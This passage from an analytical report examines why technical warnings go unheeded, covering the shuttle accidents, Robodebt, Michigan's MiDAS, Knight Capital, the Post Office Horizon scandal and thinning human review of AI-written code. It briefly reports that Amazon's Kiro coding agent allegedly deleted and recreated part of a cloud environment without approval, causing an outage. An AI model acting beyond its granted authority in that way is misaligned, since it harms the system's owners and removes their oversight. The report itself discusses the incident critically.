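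These changes make it easier for a representative to reach the regulator, but they do less to stop the regulator's managers from overruling their own staff. Pressure within Boeing also persisted. In a May 2024 company survey obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47 percent of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure. The survey covered employees more generally, so it is weak evidence of whether the representatives had become freer to speak.

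### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They told the people making the decision, in a teleconference, that it would be too cold for the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the company's recommendation not to launch. After the launch, a joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

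Both a cold launch and a warm one had badly damaged the seals, and the engineers could not say exactly at what temperature the seals would fail. NASA usually required a contractor to show that it was safe to fly, so that uncertainty would normally have counted against launching. Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how the managers could have thought they were acting responsibly. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for erosion. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had accepted the damage too, so on the eve of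 the launch they were arguing against a position they had helped to establish. Vaughan's account suggests that a manager should ask how far what counts as acceptable performance has changed since the system was approved.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, contrary to its design requirements, and that NASA had continued to fly. In January 2003, a piece of falling foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The board counted three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA never obtained the images, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

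Here too, engineers had to prove danger. They needed images to show how serious the damage was, but managers saw no need for images without evidence of serious damage. The benefits manager would put her analyst in the same position if she refused to pay for a test of the scores for irregular earners until he had proved those scores wrong.

According to the space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board saw a pattern common to the two accidents that included unvoiced concerns and information that had dropped out of briefings.

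### Authority without the knowledge to use it

In the shuttle accidents, people with knowledge lacked authority. In Iraq, some American crews of the Patriot air-defence system had the authority to hold their fire but lacked the knowledge to question the system. In March and April 2003, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for enemy missiles, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to decide and no good reason to think the system was wrong.

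John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, examined the incidents in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed training that drilled crews in routine procedures without teaching them how the system could fail, and a culture of uncritical trust in its automation. Tests had shown long before the war that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not prepared its crews for this. In these cases, being able to stop the system gave little protection without the expertise to judge when to do so. Hawley doubted that a short course could teach this expertise, since crews needed long practice with difficult and ambiguous situations.

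On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and associated it with a military code. The crew seem to have misread correct data as much as they rejected it.

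Greater scepticism might have saved the airmen over Iraq, but it would not have helped the passengers over the Persian Gulf. Neither crew could judge when its system was right, and telling crews to trust a system more or less only changes how readily they overrule it.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

An organisation needs to know where its warnings fail before it chooses a remedy. A new reporting channel won't help if nobody has noticed the fault, and training won't help an engineer whose managers have already understood and dismissed her objection.

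| What happens to the warning | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises it | Patriot crews had no grounds to question the system's classification | Practice with the system's known errors, and protection for people who speak up |
| Nobody passes it on | A Boeing representative's questions about MCAS never reached the FAA | Direct contact with the regulator, and a duty to report serious questions even if colleagues have answered them |
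| The decision-maker does not understand it | The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it | A plain account of what happens if each assumption is wrong |
| The decision-maker overrules it | FAA managers approved the MAX's rudder cable design | Written reasons, and review by someone more senior |

None of these remedies has strong evidence behind it. They are based on particular accidents, and accident reports are a poor guide to how often the same thing happens elsewhere, because investigators start with a crash and look back for people who foresaw it. The aviation journalist Christine Negroni told WHYY that MCAS appeared about half a million times in Boeing's emails and other documents. Among so many mentions, a few will look prophetic after a crash. Boeing's engineers must also have raised many worries that came to nothing, and those emails may have looked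 just as serious when they were written.

Accident reports also rarely cover warnings that worked. The House committee mentions two. During an early test flight in March 2016, a badly designed switch shut down one of the MAX's engines, and Boeing eventually fixed the switch despite some reluctance among senior officials. In May 2017, Boeing suspended MAX flights when its engine supplier reported possibly defective parts. The press reported the suspension at the time, but the engine shutdown became public only through the committee's investigation after the crashes. The advice of the pilot in the spare seat might also have gone unnoticed if the next flight had landed safely.

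Calculating how often technical warnings are right requires data on both the false alarms and the successes. The benefits agency could collect this data by logging every warning on the day an analyst gives it, along with the manager's response and what investigators later find.

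## Case reports: benefits agencies that removed the caseworker's check

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas took decisions away from the employees who used to make or check them, whereas the engineers who saw a danger at Boeing and NASA were still working on the aircraft or the shuttle. Most of the agency employees were caseworkers and nurses. They probably couldn't have read the software's code, but they knew the subject and could look at a person's circumstances and see whether a result made sense.

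### The investigation behind each debt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every two weeks, because the government cuts their payment for any fortnight in which they earn more than a set amount. The government has long compared these reports with tax records to find overpayments. Until 2015, a mismatch only started an investigation. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the old process by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Each year the Department of Human Services selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records, and only then might the department claim money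 back.

Officers occasionally divided a recipient's yearly income evenly across the fortnights, but only when they could not find the real figures. Often the recipient had first agreed that the result was about right.

The old process left most mismatches unexamined. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the later scheme that became known as Robodebt, quotes a November 2014 email in which an official put the mismatches for one financial year at 260,000 people and the department's capacity at about 30,000 reviews. Robodebt was supposed to deal with the rest. It treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it on a website. If the recipient did not respond, or confirmed the figure, the system averaged it. Some people had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website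 had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment, which the tax rules allowed. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and counts the result, $1,000, as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar above $200 (an invented rule of a typical kind), the system would calculate that the department had overpaid her by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in all, and add a 10 percent penalty of $520.

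The tax figure in this example is correct, and only the timing is wrong. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or varies. A compliance officer could have caught the error just by asking when the job ended.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually. That figure includes small differences, so it overstates how many debts were badly wrong. It was still a clear warning, and it came from the kind of system review that a manager without technical knowledge would want.

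In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. By late January 2017, it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020.

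Automation made this scale possible, but the department had first run the scheme by hand. From July 2015, while the website was still in development, employees used the tax figure to raise debts against people who did not respond, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. In early 2017, after public criticism, the minister restored a manual step before any debt could be raised by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations. The old process had protected people because an officer investigated, and adding an employee who did not investigate restored little of that protection.

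### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

The first warnings came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that debts based on averaged income might be inconsistent with the law, which based entitlement on a person's actual earnings each fortnight. A policy official there called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). By March 2015, the proposal that went to cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the legal risk, and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

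Social Services had the legal expertise, but the project was run by Human Services. In October 2014, a general manager at Human Services rebuked a colleague for sending Social Services data on the mismatches, writing that "now we have given away control of it". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this manager later engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the cabinet proposal.

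An outside check also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, looked into the scheme in 2017, Social Services got a second opinion from its own lawyers, which this time said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The department gave the Ombudsman's staff the new advice but at first withheld the old. When the staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over with an explanation that the royal commission found to be untrue. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary had also engaged in corrupt conduct, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct and decided there was too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

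In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system met legal requirements. His office had relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, who did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any. The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate but accepted much of what the departments under investigation told him about the law without checking it. In September 2019, nearly five years after the first warning, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid.

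Frontline staff could see without a lawyer's help that the sums were wrong. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, Colleen Taylor, a former compliance officer in Queensland, recalls that she and her colleagues had always avoided averaging as much as they could. Managers then told them to stop looking at files the department already held. In early 2016, she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She took her concerns to her director and, in early 2017, to the head of the department. The royal commission found that the department head failed to engage with them. Taylor retired in July 2017, according to The Canberra Times.

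Taylor knew how to tell whether a debt was real, and she was willing to say so to the department's most senior official. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had epistemic access and fitting intentions but no causal power.

When the department tried out the scheme on 2,600 people in 2015, about 60 percent did not respond, many more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing for the head of the department, but the general manager decided not to send it. The royal commission thought that either someone had told the department head the results orally or officials had been afraid to give her bad news. SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found an intimidating senior leadership and a tendency to treat criticism as delay. Anonymous staff submissions quoted by Riotact (2023) describe similar fear. People with grievances are more likely to write such submissions, but these ones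 agree with what two inquiries found.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs programmes, give managers a proper process for responding to their feedback, and have senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. These are sensible ways to uncover problems, but they would not have been enough in Taylor's case, because her message had reached the agency's leadership without changing anything.

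### What the check was worth in Michigan

Australia has no figures comparing similar cases with and without a caseworker's check, but Michigan comes closer to having them. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. According to Government Technology, MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case until August 2015, and it also reviewed claims from as early as 2007. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom were part of a $20 million settlement.

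Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, a year before it installed MiDAS, and says the software in effect replaced them. However, CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) attributed the cuts to an improving economy. Of the 432 people who lost their jobs, 177 were temporary workers hired to cope with the recession, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (2012). The agency would probably have let those temporary workers go even without the new software. The other 255 were permanent staff, so the agency also lost their experience.

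The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years and published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The software had decided 40,195 of these alone, and the agency reversed 85 percent of them. In the other 22,589, the software had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of those. (The better-known error rate of 93 percent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

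These figures can't establish whether investigators cut the error rate by about half, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the totals include only people it penalised. The totals therefore leave out the investigators' successes in clearing people. Judging how well the investigators did would require knowing how many of their cases were wrong when they received them, which nobody recorded.

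The share of errors that investigators caught depends on how many of their cases were wrong to begin with. Suppose they received 1,000 cases, 850 of them wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group. If they upheld all 150 sound cases, they must also have upheld 118 wrong ones, because 44 percent of the cases they upheld were wrong (118 of 268). They would then have caught 732 of the 850 errors, a hit rate of 86 percent. If only 44 percent of their cases were wrong to begin with, they could have caught none. The table shows the hit rates for these and two intermediate assumptions.

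| Share of cases wrong when investigators received them | Hit rate that would leave 44% wrong |
|---|---|
| 44% | 0% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 85% | 86% |

The software may have referred the harder cases, which would make the investigators look worse than they were, or the cases with better evidence, which would make them look better. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), an earlier agency statement. Some of the difference may therefore come from what claimants told the agency, and people who respond to an official letter may differ from those who don't.

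The review left out 4,955 cases that had been settled on appeal, which may have biased the comparison, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even if all of them had come from the investigators' group and been wrong, that group's error rate would have risen only from 44 to 54 percent, still far below 85 percent.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed some findings that it could no longer prove. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter to show that she was working in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer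 supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get.

Michigan had thus made much the same mistake as Australia, and did so in cases that employees handled. Reversals for all other reasons came to only about 13 percent of the cases in the interim results. The investigators probably prevented many false accusations, but how many cannot be determined from the figures. The agency could have found out by sending investigators a random sample of the cases that MiDAS flagged and counting how many they cleared.

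### Noticing an impossible result

In Arkansas, assessors used to interview disabled people who needed care at home and decide how often a caretaker should visit (Lecher, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, 2018). The care came from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In 2016, the state took away its nurses' discretion over the hours of care (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). A nurse still visited and went through 286 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups that determined their hours.

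Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, learned at one of these visits that she would get about four hours of help a day, or about 28 a week. The state's programme for younger disabled people had previously allowed up to 56 hours a week. When Dobbs protested, the assessor replied, "that's what the computer is showing me", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Residents who sued the state alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

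The assessor could see Dobbs's condition but could not explain or change the number. Apparently nobody else at the agency understood the software well enough to notice that it was wrong. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered the error only during a lawsuit. The vendor, which had the expertise in the system, had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and this mistake reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

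A nurse who still set the hours would have had good reason to doubt a large cut for someone whose lifelong condition had not improved. She might have corrected that case without finding the cause, as call screeners in Allegheny County did with faulty risk scores. But if several nurses had reported large cuts for patients with cerebral palsy, an analyst would have known to check how the system handled that condition.

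However, errors can go unnoticed even when a person is involved. In Michigan's interim results, 5 percent of the reversals, or about 340 cases, were fraud findings against people the agency had not overpaid, even though its own rules said there could be no fraud without an overpayment. An employee had taken some part in every one of those cases.

### Contact with the person affected

One fact from the recipient would have corrected many of the false debts in Australia, but the department had made it hard to supply. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to direct people to the website. Some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. Other people logged on and confirmed the employer's yearly figure because it was correct, but the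 website did not warn them that the system would then average it.

Northern Express describes a similar case involving a Michigan claimant named Martin. Her part-time employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until near the end. A phone call asking how she calculated her weekly income could have settled the matter. In the agency's interim results, 15 percent of reversals came after staff reached a claimant and got new information.

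Removing this contact was supposed to save money, but Australia's scheme never came close to its promised savings, partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries. The royal commission heard that bringing in these staff caused further difficulties, and they are very unlikely to have had the experience of the compliance officers who used to do the investigating.

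### What caseworkers could not have fixed

The old arrangements had faults. Australia's compliance officers would have left about 230,000 of the 260,000 people with mismatches unexamined, and some of them had surely received too much. The royal commission argued that officers already chose the files with the largest discrepancies, and so had probably recovered most of the money. That seems likely, but it is a guess, because nobody had opened the other files. The Anti-Corruption Commission also says that the old process led to few overestimates and few complaints, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence because someone who trusts the department may pay a wrong debt without arguing.

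People make mistakes in these decisions too, and their record in Michigan was poor even after the state stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the agency's decisions that came before them. Some of those decisions may have dated from the MiDAS years, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower.

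Caseworkers also could not have corrected some of the failures. In Australia, averaging was unlawful however carefully an officer applied it, and officers could not cancel a measure that cabinet had approved. They could have reduced the harm by finding payslips and basing debts on actual fortnightly earnings instead of averages, but the scheme's managers had told staff not to do this.

In May 2018, a judge in Arkansas barred the algorithm on procedural grounds, because the state had not given the public adequate notice of it. The Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges that its notice had not explained the nature or significance of the change. Officials said the ban left them unable to enrol new people or carry out regular assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. They could not simply go back to relying on nurses, because a federal official told them that nurses could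 not use discretion in allocating hours. The state then adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula, and its Supreme Court found that this complied with the judge's order. Winning the lawsuit did not bring back the old assessments. According to the advocates' account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, 30 percent of the people in the programme were found ineligible for any care under a later system that also used algorithms.

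The agencies could have kept investigating some cases without investigating every one. Australia's department could have set aside 500 of its 30,000 annual reviews for a random sample of the debts that averaging produced, and had experienced officers investigate them the old way. That sample would have measured the share of false debts to within about four or five percentage points and taken less than 2 percent of the officers' time. It would also have kept some officers in practice at investigating debts, a skill the department turned out to need.

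## Case reports: software changed or trusted without an independent technical check

An experienced caseworker in Australia or Michigan could often tell from a claimant's file that a debt was false. A fault in trading or accounting software is harder to see, and someone with system expertise usually has to look for it. At the American stockbroker Knight Capital, a faulty change went live without anyone looking for faults first. At Britain's Post Office, some people knew about the faults, but courts still convicted hundreds of branch operators based on the software's figures. AI models now write a growing share of new code, often faster than anyone can read it, so managers without technical expertise may depend on engineers who haven't read the code.

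### One server out of eight

In 2012, Knight accounted for about ten percent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

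Knight wrote new code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code went into a router, software that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop once an order was complete.

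Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server. Installing in stages gave little protection, probably because orders that used the flag only started arriving when the programme opened on 1 August.

That morning, before trading began at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending new orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million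 for each of those minutes.

Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not display it. No procedure told the technology team when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

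The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. This seems right, and the check would have needed much less skill than writing the code, because a second technician only had to confirm that all eight servers matched. A manager without technical knowledge could have insisted on this comparison, even though she could not have found the missing code herself. She could also have ordered the disconnection without knowing what was wrong, because a position far above its limit was reason enough.

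Knight's chief executive did have a formal role in overseeing these controls. In March 2012, he signed a certificate required by an SEC rule, without noticing that it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, but these gave little assurance because the reviews behind them had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

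### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Knight's fault became apparent within minutes, but the faults in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, stayed in dispute for two decades. Horizon showed more money than subpostmasters, who run post office branches, actually had, so some appeared to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* cites a public inquiry's figures of about 1,000 prosecutions, all but 50 to 60 of which led to a conviction.

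That inquiry, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in both the original system and its successor, Horizon Online, had shown gains and losses that did not exist. He was satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this about Horizon Online. He also found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the original system could make errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). The Post Office nevertheless maintained what Williams called a "fiction" that its figures were accurate.

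Many Post Office managers could not have evaluated the software themselves, but ignorance does not fully explain the prosecutions. People at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about the faults, yet this did not change what the Post Office told the courts. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence behind the prosecutions, although it did not itself prosecute subpostmasters. In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about. The Court of Appeal described this advice in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), when it quashed 39 convictions. The people already convicted did not see the advice until their appeals, more than seven years later.

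The Post Office lacked, or did not use, the independent in-house knowledge that a British nuclear site must keep as an "intelligent customer". A manager there could have taken a random sample of disputed shortfalls and paid an engineer with no ties to Fujitsu to trace each one through the transaction records. The results would have shown her that some of the missing money had never existed, even if she did not understand the software. Her superiors might not have accepted that finding.

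The inquiry has not yet published its final findings on Fujitsu's responsibility. Williams said in July 2026 that the other five volumes were still in preparation and that people he intends to criticise were getting a chance to respond. The Post Office replaced Horizon Online in 2017 with a version that it was still using, with some changes, when the first volume appeared. Williams had initially assumed that this version was much more reliable, but he wrote that a later volume would explain why that assumption might not be wholly justified.

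### The presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence also disadvantaged the subpostmasters. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials in England and Wales unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended abolishing this requirement, and the Law Gazette says the Post Office "got its way" when Parliament did so. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that this burdens anyone who disputes a computer record.

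A subpostmaster could hardly meet that burden when Fujitsu held the records of known faults. NASA's managers had placed a similar burden on engineers by requiring them to prove that a launch was unsafe. The old rule also had a drawback, since a sound prosecution could fail on a technicality. A duty to disclose a system's known faults before relying on its figures might avoid both problems, although it would depend on the supplier keeping honest records.

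Reform has been slow. In the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ministers asked for views on the presumption, summarising it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported an amendment that would have set new requirements for admitting computer evidence. The presumption still stood when the House of Lords debated the bill on 10 March 2026, and a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) called it an "absurdity". A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

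### When a model writes the code

A manager who cannot read a program could once ask its author why it worked as it did. If an AI model wrote the program, the engineer who submitted it may know only the model's explanation, and relying on that is like relying on a supplier's account of its own system. In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes releasing a tool in a programming language he says he cannot write.

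Programmers usually check each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can read before they become part of the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, 17 percent showed traces of AI authorship. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, and that share barely changed over more than two years. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests.

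Reviewers also wrote fewer comments relative to the amount of code. By this measure, comments on AI-assisted changes fell to 36 percent of their early 2024 level, and comments on other changes fell to 46 percent. Longer pull requests could explain part of this, but reviewers also report heavier workloads. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

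### Amazon's disputed outages

If less review lets more faults through, it should lead to more outages. The best-known reports of outages concern Amazon, which disputes most of them. Its online shop went down for about six hours in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, and Amazon blamed a software deployment. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes, among other factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of AI were not yet fully established.

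Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, reportedly wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon's denial makes it uncertain that the company ever adopted the approval rule, though several outlets reported it as settled.

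An earlier case involved Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed human error. According to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, the company described two December outages as "extremely limited", with one affecting a single service in parts of mainland China, and treats such incidents as access problems. Amazon may be right about the cause, but an agent that can delete an environment without anyone's approval is still an oversight problem, whoever gave it access.

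These reports are too few and too disputed to show that AI-written code causes more outages than human-written code, or that approval by senior engineers would prevent such outages. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, and a senior engineer who has to approve everything junior colleagues write with AI may soon be approving changes without reading them.

### Twice the output, thinner review

That happened to some extent at a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 percent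 of pull requests as AI-authored.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. People left written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent. The total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 at the start, about 11 had no human review. Later there were roughly 310, and about 99 of them had none, nine times as many. The number with written comments rose too, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total, but on a much smaller share of the code.

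The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best available evidence that a company can reduce human review without a sudden rise in faults.

It is weaker evidence that the review was unnecessary. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, so a low figure, as with override rates, can mean either good code or inattentive engineers. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They warn that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to succeed, because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

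### Checking code that nobody can read in full

Some engineers have had AI rewrite whole programs. GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent to the programming language Rust in about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited a single engineer and $120,000 of AI use. At an assumed and generous speed of 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read the code once.

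GitHub used automated tests and human review, and replaced the program in pieces through 128 pull requests. The new parts ran alongside the old ones while the company continued to release updates. A fault would therefore usually appear soon after the piece that caused it was added, making it easier to find. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also moved the software behind another product, Copilot Cowork, to Rust while customers were using it.

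*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller account of the checking. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and whose model did the rewriting, so he has a stake in how the project is judged, but his account includes the failures. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, and he wanted a Rust version that behaved the same way.

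He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing the change but not the first copy's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning removed one source of bias, although copies of the same model may still miss the same errors.

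The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than a million checks of how the program behaves. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. Sumner added the rewrite to the main code after 11 days, when every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read much of the new code beside the old. Users could then try a preview version before the official release. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

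The tests still missed at least 19 faults that the old version did not have, all since fixed. One was a temporary value left in by the translation, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects hit the limit. Another fault appeared only in the release version, because Rust removes certain checks from that version and one of them also performed a step the program needed. Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version fixes, so users probably gained overall.

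### Who decides that the tests are enough

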